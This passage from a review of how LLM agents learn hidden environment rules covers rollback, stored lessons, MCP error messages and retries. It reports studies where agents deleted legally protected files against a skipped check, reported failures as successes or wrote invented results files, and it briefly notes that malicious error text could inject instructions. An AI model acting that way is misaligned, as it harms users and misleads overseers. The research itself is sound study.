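| Predictions corrected by rules | 69% |
| Rules in both places | 67% |

Asking a model to predict the outcome of its actions was almost useless until it had the learned rules.

### What the rule learner got for free

The researchers had written scripts that turned the text of each ALFWorld run into a structured list, with a separate entry for the item in the agent's hand. The model therefore didn't have to reconstruct the state itself, and the separate entry was a hint that what the agent was holding might matter.

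The prompt also included an instruction to write rules without mentioning any specific item or tool. A general rule can express the carrying limit, but the instruction discourages a rule such as "hand towels can't be washed". WALL-E's three rules for cleaning require that the agent is holding the object, that the basin is reachable, and that the agent is at the basin. In the recorded towel run, the agent met all three conditions when it failed to wash the hand towel, so WALL-E's rules could not have explained that failure, though they could have explained the failed pickups.

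The rules are also all-or-nothing. In Minecraft, WALL-E learned that gathering resources fails without full daylight. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that gathering at night sometimes succeeds and that their method can't represent such randomness. Such a rule may be hard to correct, because an agent that obeys it never gathers at night and so never records a success that would refute it.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added a graph of requirements, such as the materials for an item, and a map of where the agent had seen things. This version solved 98% of ALFWorld games after four rounds, about four more games than the original.

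### Exploring before the first task

An agent can also look for rules before it starts a task. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called dynamics grounding. A language model first invents users with different goals, such as a newcomer who wants to know what happens after searching for a flight without choosing a date. An agent pursues these goals, with instructions to try actions it hasn't tried before. A model compares the observations before and after each action and writes down what the action did, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. Another model removes trivial and repeated entries, and the rest go into the prompt for every later task.

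The method used ten exploratory runs per environment. With GPT-4.1 on BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions over several turns, the success rate rose from 55.5% to 64.0%. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the results varied a great deal:

| WebArena tasks | Number of tasks | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 after exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
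| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |

The paper reports an overall rise from 30% to 35%, but the 30% figure doesn't match the results for the separate sites. Weighting those results by the number of tasks gives a rise from about 34% to 35%, or seven more tasks out of 812. The large gain on tasks that span several sites barely affects the total because there are only 48 of them, and results on the three largest groups of tasks got slightly worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that where a site behaves as expected, the extra text adds little information and may distract the agent.

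The gain for GPT-4o mini, from 12% to 18%, matches its results by site. A separately trained model that predicted the next page raised the same agent's score to only 13.5%.

In the ablations, GPT-4o mini did as well with rules from its own exploration (19%) as with rules that GPT-4.1 had collected (18%), so the useful information probably came from the websites and not from the stronger model's general knowledge. Filtering the rules raised the success rate on BFCLv3 from 61.0% to 64.0%.

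Exploring one website used about 7 million tokens, which is worthwhile only if the agent will do many tasks there. The method also relies on informative observations. When a click opens a calendar, the new page shows what the click did. When the only response is "Nothing happens.", a model would have to compare several attempts to find the cause, but this method writes each rule from a single action.

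Chen, Liu and colleagues tested a different remedy for agents that use the wrong form of a command. Their method slightly adjusts the model's output at each step towards the wording in its current context, so the agent is more likely to click "Go" on a site that has no button called "Search". This raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by 1 to 3.6 points across four sets of tasks.

### Repairing a failure without learning a general lesson

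WALL-E learned from both successful and failed actions. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn useful lessons from failed runs alone. For each model, the researchers chose tasks that it had failed in all three attempts. The agent worked through these tasks and updated its stored lessons after each failure or batch of failures. It saw the environment's ordinary replies but not the official verdict on whether it had completed the task.

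The researchers used three existing systems. ReasoningBank stores notes and retrieves the relevant ones for each task, SkillOpt edits a document of instructions, and Evo-Harness maintains both general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task. After an update, the agent retried the tasks that had led to it. The researchers also tested the agent on new tasks from the same environment.

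The lessons often helped with the original task but rarely with new ones. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered 11.1% of the Reddit tasks it had failed, but its successes on 27 unseen Reddit tasks fell from 15 to 13. In an online shopping game, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on new tasks fell from 31.06 to 23.79 out of 100. One exception was Qwen3.5-27B, whose shopping score rose from 21.64 to 32.18 with SkillOpt. Extending the ALFWorld experiment to 800 tasks did not produce steady gains.

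Human reviewers compared each lesson with the run it came from and found that many were wrong. The figures below are for ALFWorld with Evo-Harness. One update could contain several errors.

| Error in the update | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a harmful step as good practice | 29.9% | 21.2% |
| Blames the wrong cause | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Drops a condition or overstates what the run showed | 31.5% | 25.7% |
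| Gives an instruction likely to cause more failures | 36.2% | 23.9% |

In one run of the shopping game, a correct diagnosis became a false rule. The agent typed a new search while on a page of search results and got the message "Invalid action!" It correctly worked out that it had to click "Back to Search" before searching again. But the stored lesson was that it must always click that button on a results page. An agent that obeyed this rule could never open a product, so it could never buy anything.

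When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct, agents recovered slightly more of their original failures in all five combinations of model, system and environment tested. On new tasks, however, four of the five still did no better than an agent with no lessons. The researchers found that even the correct lessons were tied to particular steps of the original task.

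This is surprising for ALFWorld because every game has the same rules, so a correct statement of the carrying limit would apply to all of them. The models may already have known the general rules, in which case they failed for other reasons and learned little from the lessons.

Lessons from successful runs helped more with new tasks than lessons from failures did. Showing the agent the official verdict, or letting it continue a failed run to investigate, brought smaller gains. The comparison isn't exact because the successful runs came from different, easier tasks. But successes tend to be stronger evidence about preconditions than failures, and they also give the agent a complete procedure to copy.

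### When to go back, how far, and what to keep

A stored lesson can't undo what the agent has already done, so Rollback-Induced Reflection, the method used in the recorded towel run, keeps notes and also returns the agent to an earlier step. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* divides the decision into when to review the run, where to return, and what to remember.

A review takes place when the agent asks for one or when it has taken a certain number of steps since the last. After each review that lets the run continue, the reviewer gives an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the next interval:

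*L* = *L*min + (1 − ρ)(*L*max − *L*min)

With the standard limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 1 leads to another review after 4 steps, and an urgency of 0 allows 8. The reviewer can refuse the agent's request. If an action keeps having no effect, the reviewer is instructed to let the agent test for an unmet precondition before rolling back, since the agent can often fix the problem without a rollback. For example, it can put down a towel in one step.

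If the reviewer approves a rollback, the model first picks out a short range of steps that probably contains the original mistake. It then looks for the latest step in that range from which the cause of the failure would be gone:

*r*\* = max { *i* in the range : returning to step *i* removes the cause }

Rolling back to the latest such step preserves as much progress as possible. If the agent can't pick anything up because its hand is full with a towel, the right choice is the point just before it took the towel.

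The memory kept after a rollback has four parts: the goal, facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of the latest failure. Facts and history accumulate, but each new explanation replaces the last. The memory deliberately leaves out the agent's current state, because a note such as "The agent is holding a towel" would be false after a rollback to a step where the agent's hand was empty.

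These are the success rates for ReAct and for the full method. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, files and code.

| Model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, full method | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, full method | GAIA, ReAct | GAIA, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 67.16% | 81.30% | 31.37% | 36.67% | 19.08% | 23.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.82% | 94.03% | 67.89% | 76.75% | 34.87% | 37.50% |
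| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.27% | 99.25% | 70.11% | 79.70% | 49.34% | 50.66% |

The same model acted, reviewed and wrote the notes, so the gains don't come from a stronger helper. The process takes extra computation, though, and DeepSeek-V3 made about ten additional model calls per task on ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, the strongest model already succeeded in 96.27% of games, so it had little room to improve. Its rise to 99.25% amounts to four of the 134 games.

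### Whether rollback and notes need each other

The researchers also tested each half of the method separately on ScienceWorld. The "notes only" version keeps the reviews and the memory but never returns to an earlier step. The "rollback only" version returns to earlier steps but doesn't show the agent the notes.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 31.37% | 67.89% | 70.11% |
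| Notes only | 33.95% | 70.48% | 75.64% |
| Rollback only | 35.42% | 69.37% | 74.17% |
| Both | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |

Every model did best with both components, but there is no consistent sign that each makes the other more effective. With DeepSeek-V3, the combined gain over ReAct was 8.9 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The combined gain was equal to the sum with Qwen3.8-27B and smaller than the sum with Qwen3-14B.

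*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* proves that the best policy that can roll back to any step does at least as well as the best policy with a restricted choice of steps. The proof doesn't apply to a language model that chooses badly. Qwen3.8-27B completed 71.59% of the tasks when it always returned to the start, and 71.96% when it chose a step without first narrowing the range. Both results are below the 75.64% it completed with notes and no rollback. A competing method, GA-Rollback, lowered DeepSeek-V3's success on ALFWorld from 85.82% to 62.69%.

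Timing also mattered for some models. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 76.75% to 69.00% when reviews came at fixed intervals, even though it reviewed its runs and rolled back more often. For Qwen3-14B, the fixed schedule worked as well as the flexible one.

### Why a wrong rule can be worse than none

An agent with no notes may waste a step on a command that can't work. An agent with a false note may never try the command it needs, as may have happened with the cloth in the towel run. Let *q* be the probability that a note is correct, *s* the number of steps it saves if it is correct, and *h* the harm if it is wrong, measured in steps. Obeying the note pays off on average only if:

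*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *h*

Suppose a note says that the agent can't pick up a certain cloth. If the note is right, obeying it saves one failed attempt. If the note is wrong and the task needs that cloth, obeying it loses the game, which might be as bad as wasting 30 steps. On these numbers, the agent should obey the note only if the note is more than about 97% likely to be correct (30/31). Otherwise, it should spend a step trying to pick up the cloth.

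A false note can also stay in memory because it keeps the agent from taking the action that would expose the mistake. Zhao and colleagues traced one such note through later runs. After a failed call in a customer-support simulation, an agent stored the rule that it should transfer the customer to a person if three explanations of a setting hadn't worked. In a later run, an agent had just decided to guide a customer through turning on data roaming when it recalled the rule and transferred the call instead, leaving six required actions undone. In another run, the agent confused the customer by describing internal commands as menu items, then used that confusion as grounds for a transfer. Both calls failed, but they weren't rerun without the rule, so it isn't certain that the rule caused the failures.

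A rule can also be correct when the agent stores it and become false later. *Experience Rot* (2026) changed how tools worked without telling the agents. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with earlier successful experience did worse than agents with none, because they had stopped checking their results and reported failures as successes. The old rule was explicit in the agents' experience, so these tests don't show how agents treat a rule they found by trial and error.

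### Checks on stored rules

The simplest check is to not store doubtful lessons. The prompt in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) lets a model save a rule only if an observation links a decision to progress or to an avoided error, and it explicitly excludes unexplained failures. "Nothing happens." would usually count as an unexplained failure. The agent would avoid storing a false cause, but it would also have no record that the command had failed.

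*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) also requires evidence, and its prompt further requires each memory to be specific, change how the agent would act, and not repeat another memory. These conditions would exclude the towel run's note that an item must be "interactable" before the agent can take it. They might still allow the false note about the cloth, which was specific and seemed to have supporting evidence.

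A stronger check is to test the rule against further evidence. WALL-E can do this automatically because its rules are programs that make predictions about recorded actions. SkillOpt keeps an edit only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. Zhao and colleagues think this may be why its scores on new tasks fluctuated less than those of the other two systems, although the gains were small.

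*MemGuard* (2026) checks the same run several times. In one example, an agent had failed to update an order and stored the advice to search by customer name and edit the first row. The advice was wrong because the table was sorted by the time of the last update. A memory system without these repeated checks reused the advice, and the next task failed. MemGuard's checks gave conflicting results on whether the original task had succeeded, so it kept the advice provisional and later recommended that the agent confirm the row's identifier before editing.

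Because these checks all happen at the time of storage, they cannot detect later changes in the environment. In *Experience Rot*, checking the result of a stored procedure reliably helped but required more model calls. Labelling memories with a version number or pointing the agent to the documentation did not reliably help.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Rollback is easy in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld because the program can restart the game and replay the earlier commands. For GAIA, the researchers restored the files in the agent's workspace. But *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* acknowledges that returning to a checkpoint can't retract an email the agent has already sent.

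Exploration before deployment has a similar limit. Chen, Liu and colleagues assume that an agent can experiment freely before it gets a task, and WebArena allows this because its sites are self-hosted copies. On a real shopping site, an agent testing the order button might make a purchase.

If an agent can't undo an action, it has to check a doubtful rule before acting on it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that the amount of checking should depend on the action as well as the memory. It gives the example of a customer's address, stored 60 days ago with a confidence of 0.72. If the parcel is cheap to replace, confirming the address may cost more than an occasional mistake. Suppose a check costs $1 and always gives the right answer. If a wrong delivery costs $2, sending the parcel without checking has an expected loss of $0.56 (0.28 × $2), which is less than the cost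 of the check, so the agent should send it. If a wrong delivery costs $200, the expected loss is $56, and the agent should check first.

Stored experience can make an agent skip this kind of check. In a simulated office task from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to apply rules for deleting old files. It could first test the rules on the real list of files, which would have revealed eleven years of correspondence that the company was legally required to keep. Without a stored note, the agent ran the test and stopped in all ten runs. With a note from an earlier, harmless deletion of a scheduled job, it skipped the test and deleted the correspondence in all ten, and the system kept no earlier versions of the files.

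## What deployed tools report and how builders can respond

Outside games, agents seldom get a reply as uninformative as "Nothing happens." In September 2026, Xu and Wu surveyed the error messages of 150 popular Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools for tasks such as searching files or opening support tickets. Nearly every message included a cause, but problems were more common in the advice that followed.

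### The survey

Xu and Wu chose the servers with the most stars on GitHub, leaving out any that hadn't been updated in the past year. From each server's code, they collected up to 30 messages that a failing tool sends to the model, for a total of 3,001. OpenAI's Codex then labelled each message by whether it gave the caller a next step and, if so, whether that step was right only under conditions the server couldn't detect, such as which other tools the caller had.

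| Type of failure | Messages | With a next step | Step depends on the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, permissions and rate limits | 209 | 128 | 99 |
| Everything else | 2,792 | 821 | 378 |
| Total | 3,001 | 949 | 477 |

The first row covers failures that an agent usually can't diagnose by rereading its own call. Servers give advice most often for these failures, and 77% of that advice depends on the caller, compared with 46% for other failures. An agent with only the server's tools can't carry out 93 of the 99 steps that depend on the caller. Those 93 steps involve changing a configuration (55), using a web page (24), running a terminal command (13) or waiting (1). In 12 of the credential errors, the server had a tool that could have fixed the problem, but the message gave a different instruction.

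A coding agent with a terminal could follow some of this advice. The server can't tell whether an agent has a terminal, because the request is the same either way. Xu and Wu trace the problem to the web services behind many MCP servers, whose developers wrote the error messages for human programmers.

The survey counts each place in the code equally, regardless of how often agents see the message it produces. A stated cause can also be vague or wrong. ScienceWorld's "No known action matches that input." would probably count as stating a cause, although it misled the agent with the battery.

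### Official guidance

The *Tools* (2026) section of the Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request itself, for example that it names a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means that the tool received the request but couldn't carry it out. The program that connects the model to the server should pass execution errors to the model, but it doesn't have to pass on protocol errors. In the specification's example of an execution error, the agent receives both a rule, that the departure date must be in the future, and the current date, which it needs to follow that rule.

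A server that puts an error in the wrong category can therefore hide a good explanation from the model. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal since adopted into the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor tended to send a flight-booking tool dates in 2024, which had already passed. The tool's reason for rejecting them never reached the model, which made the same call three times. Under the new rule, servers must report invalid arguments as execution errors. The proposal includes no measurements to support its prediction that agents will complete more tasks.

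The explanation in the server's log may never have reached an agent that repeats itself, so anyone investigating a loop should first check what text the model received.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from 2025, recommends error messages that suggest specific improvements instead of opaque codes. It also suggests describing a tool as one would to a new colleague and stating any implicit conventions, which would document some of the hidden rules. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* recommends replacing "failed" with a message that explains what went wrong and what to try next, such as "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds."

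Like most of the rate-limit advice in the survey, that example doesn't name the call to repeat, and an agent without a clock may have no way to wait. In Xu and Wu's experiment with OpenAI models, agents recovered far more often when the message named the call, though Claude may respond differently. Xu and Wu also point out that neither the specification nor Anthropic's guide for tool authors addresses whether the agent reading the message can carry out the suggested step.

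### What agent frameworks do after a failed call

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that handles the exchange between model and tools. LangChain, a popular one, has an optional component that retries a failed call up to two times. It waits about a second before the first retry and longer before the second, and it reports the failure to the model only if every attempt fails. A separate component, *ToolErrorMiddleware*, turns errors the developer has selected into messages for the model. Any other error that reaches it stops the run.

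When a tool call fails, Google's *Reflect and Retry* plugin for its ADK framework gives the model guidance on reflecting on the failure and correcting the call. By default, it allows three more attempts per tool before raising an error. Models also retry without such a plugin. Anthropic says that Claude will correct and retry an invalid call two or three times before apologising to the user.

Automatic repetition suits a dropped connection, but it can't help an agent whose hand is full. Google's approach suits hidden rules better because the model can change something between attempts. Google's plugin still has to detect the failure. "Nothing happens." arrives as an ordinary reply, so a handler triggered only by software errors would miss it. The plugin lets developers add their own test for such failures.

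In October 2026 Woo and colleagues looked for controlled evaluations of the handlers in several frameworks and found none. Developers who accept the default number of retries are therefore relying on the designers' judgement. Some evidence supports the general idea of reflecting on a failed call. *Failure makes the agent stronger* reports better recovery and fewer redundant calls after training models to diagnose a failure before correcting it. But that training changes the model, and a handler that only adds a prompt may achieve less.

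### Naming the cause and a usable repair

The best-supported change is for the tool to name the unmet precondition and, where possible, a repair that the agent can make with the server's own tools. Here is how ALFWorld and ScienceWorld might have answered the agents in the recorded runs:

| Why the command failed | A more useful reply (invented) |
|---|---|
| The agent's hand was full | "You can hold only one object, and you are holding handtowel 1. Put it down, then take cloth 3 again." |
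| The game doesn't let anyone wash a hand towel | "A handtowel can't be cleaned in this game. Repeating the command won't help." |
| The battery was in another room | "There is no battery in this room." |

The first reply gives the general rule as well as the next step because the agent may need the rule again later in the game. The controlled experiments described earlier support naming the cause and the fix when the agent can't see what went wrong in its call, but they didn't test whether an agent applies the rule to its next pickup.

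Woo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a program added the violated condition and the available recovery tools to the tool's reply. Success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The program added both at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

The second reply in the table doesn't include a fix, but it can still stop the agent from trying again. Woo and colleagues tested a similar case with Qwen Code, a coding agent, on six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. Given guidance to stop and tell the user, the agent did so in all 12 runs (six with each of two models). Without the guidance, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with the smaller model and 50% with the larger one. It wrote a results file with invented data in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively.

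An agent's developer usually can't rewrite another company's error messages but can edit them before the model reads them. Xu and Wu wrote a one-sentence prompt for deleting suggested steps from error messages. Running it on all 949 survey messages that contained a suggested step cost nine cents. Among the 764 messages where the step could be separated from the cause, the prompt removed the step from 752 but left the rest of the message unchanged in only 548. Such a filter makes sense for expired credentials, where the cause already makes the repair clear. For rate limits, it would delete the instruction to call again, which the agent needs.

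### Showing the relevant state

A tool can also report facts relevant to a failed action without explaining the rule. ALFWorld could reply, "Nothing happens. You are holding handtowel 1." The agent would still have to infer that holding the towel caused the failure, but the clue would be in the same message.

Some games list only the actions currently possible, but an MCP server can't do this with its list of tools. Under the specification, the list may depend on the caller's permissions but must not change as a side effect of the caller's other requests. For example, a server for ALFWorld couldn't remove `take` whenever the agent's hand was full, so it would have to report the hand's contents in its replies.

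The specification suggests using an explicit identifier for information that must last across several calls. A shopping server might create a basket, return its number and require that number whenever the agent adds an item. If baskets expire after a day, the tool's description should state this, and a call with an expired number should return an error stating that the basket has expired, so that the agent can create a new one.

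The evidence for showing more state is weaker than the evidence for better messages. In *GroundAct*, a complete description of the environment helped a model find the tools it needed but hurt it on tasks that needed a second agent. The reviewer in the towel run had a report on the agent's state and still blamed the sink. Briefly stating what the agent is holding is a smaller change than either of these and is less likely to obscure the important fact.

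### Changes to the agent's own program

The program that runs an agent can keep a list of commands that had no effect and flag any that the model repeats. It is hard to tell when a repeat is reasonable. In the invented towel run, step 4 repeats step 3 with nothing changed, so the program should flag it. Step 6 repeats the command again, but the agent has put the towel down by then, so the program should allow it.

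The program could handle both steps correctly by clearing its list after every successful action. But an agent could then walk to the sink and back and try the cloth again, still holding the towel. Clearing the list only when the agent's hand gains or loses an object would prevent this, but the programmer would already have to know that the hand matters.

Google's plugin counts failures for each tool instead of looking for identical commands. If `take` were a single tool, failed attempts to take a cloth, a bar of soap and a spray bottle would all count towards the same limit. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends automatically cutting off tools that keep failing and warns against using the same retry policy for every tool.

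In the experiment on very small models, blocking repeats reduced repetition but didn't raise the number of completed tasks. The program could instead ask the model to compare the failure with the last time a similar command worked, change one thing that differed and try again. For the agent with the towel, the last successful pickup began with an empty hand. Planning programs that choose informative tests learn rules efficiently, and prompts to test opposites helped some language models with number puzzles. Both results support this advice only indirectly, because neither involved an agent stuck on an unexplained error.

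If the run ends before the agent finds the cause, its notes should separate what happened from what it suspects. A useful entry about the cloth would be:

- **Observed:** `take cloth 3 from countertop 1` had no effect while the agent was holding handtowel 1.
- **Possible causes:** the full hand, or something about the cloth.
- **Not yet tried:** the same command with an empty hand.

The actual note from the towel run, that cloth 3 wasn't interactable, omitted the condition and the test that hadn't been run. Zhao and colleagues found similar faults in many stored lessons, but removing the incorrect lessons rarely helped agents with new tasks. Better notes may therefore mostly prevent harm.

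### When a tool can't explain, or shouldn't

A tool can't always detect why an action failed. A server that passes requests to another company's service may receive only an error code or no answer at all. An error message that gives a guessed cause may mislead the agent, as ScienceWorld's did with the battery. Reporting the observation ("The service didn't answer within 30 seconds") is safer than reporting an inference ("The service is down").

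Explanations can also reveal protected information. A message saying that the user isn't allowed to open `redundancies-march.docx` confirms that the file exists. MCP servers must remove unsafe content from their output, and LangChain advises developers to name the type of error instead of passing on the original message, which may contain internal details. LangChain's sample code omits even the type and returns only the message that the tool "failed; fix the input and retry." This protects internal details but gives the model little more information than "Nothing happens."

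An error message can often omit sensitive details and still include the fix, such as the name of the login tool in Xu and Wu's missing-permission scenarios.

Text from a tool may also be malicious. Woo and colleagues got their best overall results by restating the error in a new user message, but they warn that this gives the error text more authority. An attacker who controlled the error message could use it to give the agent instructions, a risk the study did not test.

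### Retrying an action that may have worked

An action can succeed even when the reply fails. If an agent pays a bill and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the payment may still have gone through. A program that automatically repeats the call twice could then charge the customer three times. LangChain's retry component applies to every tool unless the developer limits it.

Woo and colleagues recommend advising a retry only when the call just reads information, is known to be safe to repeat, or goes to a system that detects duplicates. For other calls, OpenAI's *Functions* recommends saving each result under its call's identifier and, if no result was saved, checking the outcome before running the function again.

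The server sometimes has better information than the agent about whether a retry is safe. One of Xu and Wu's rate-limit messages included an instruction to wait a few seconds and call `place_order` again. Retrying was safe because the limit had blocked the request before it reached the ordering service. A server with this information can report that no order exists yet, but an agent that receives only a timeout would have to look up the order before retrying.

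### Effects on benchmarks

Better error messages would make ALFWorld easier, but they would also change what it measures, just as listing the legal moves in the prompt does.

Benchmark designers could offer one version with generic error messages and another with messages that explain the error, and publish both scores. The version with explanations would be more informative for a company whose tools explain their errors, while the generic version remains the relevant test for a researcher studying hidden rules. The gap between the scores would show how much each model depends on explanations.
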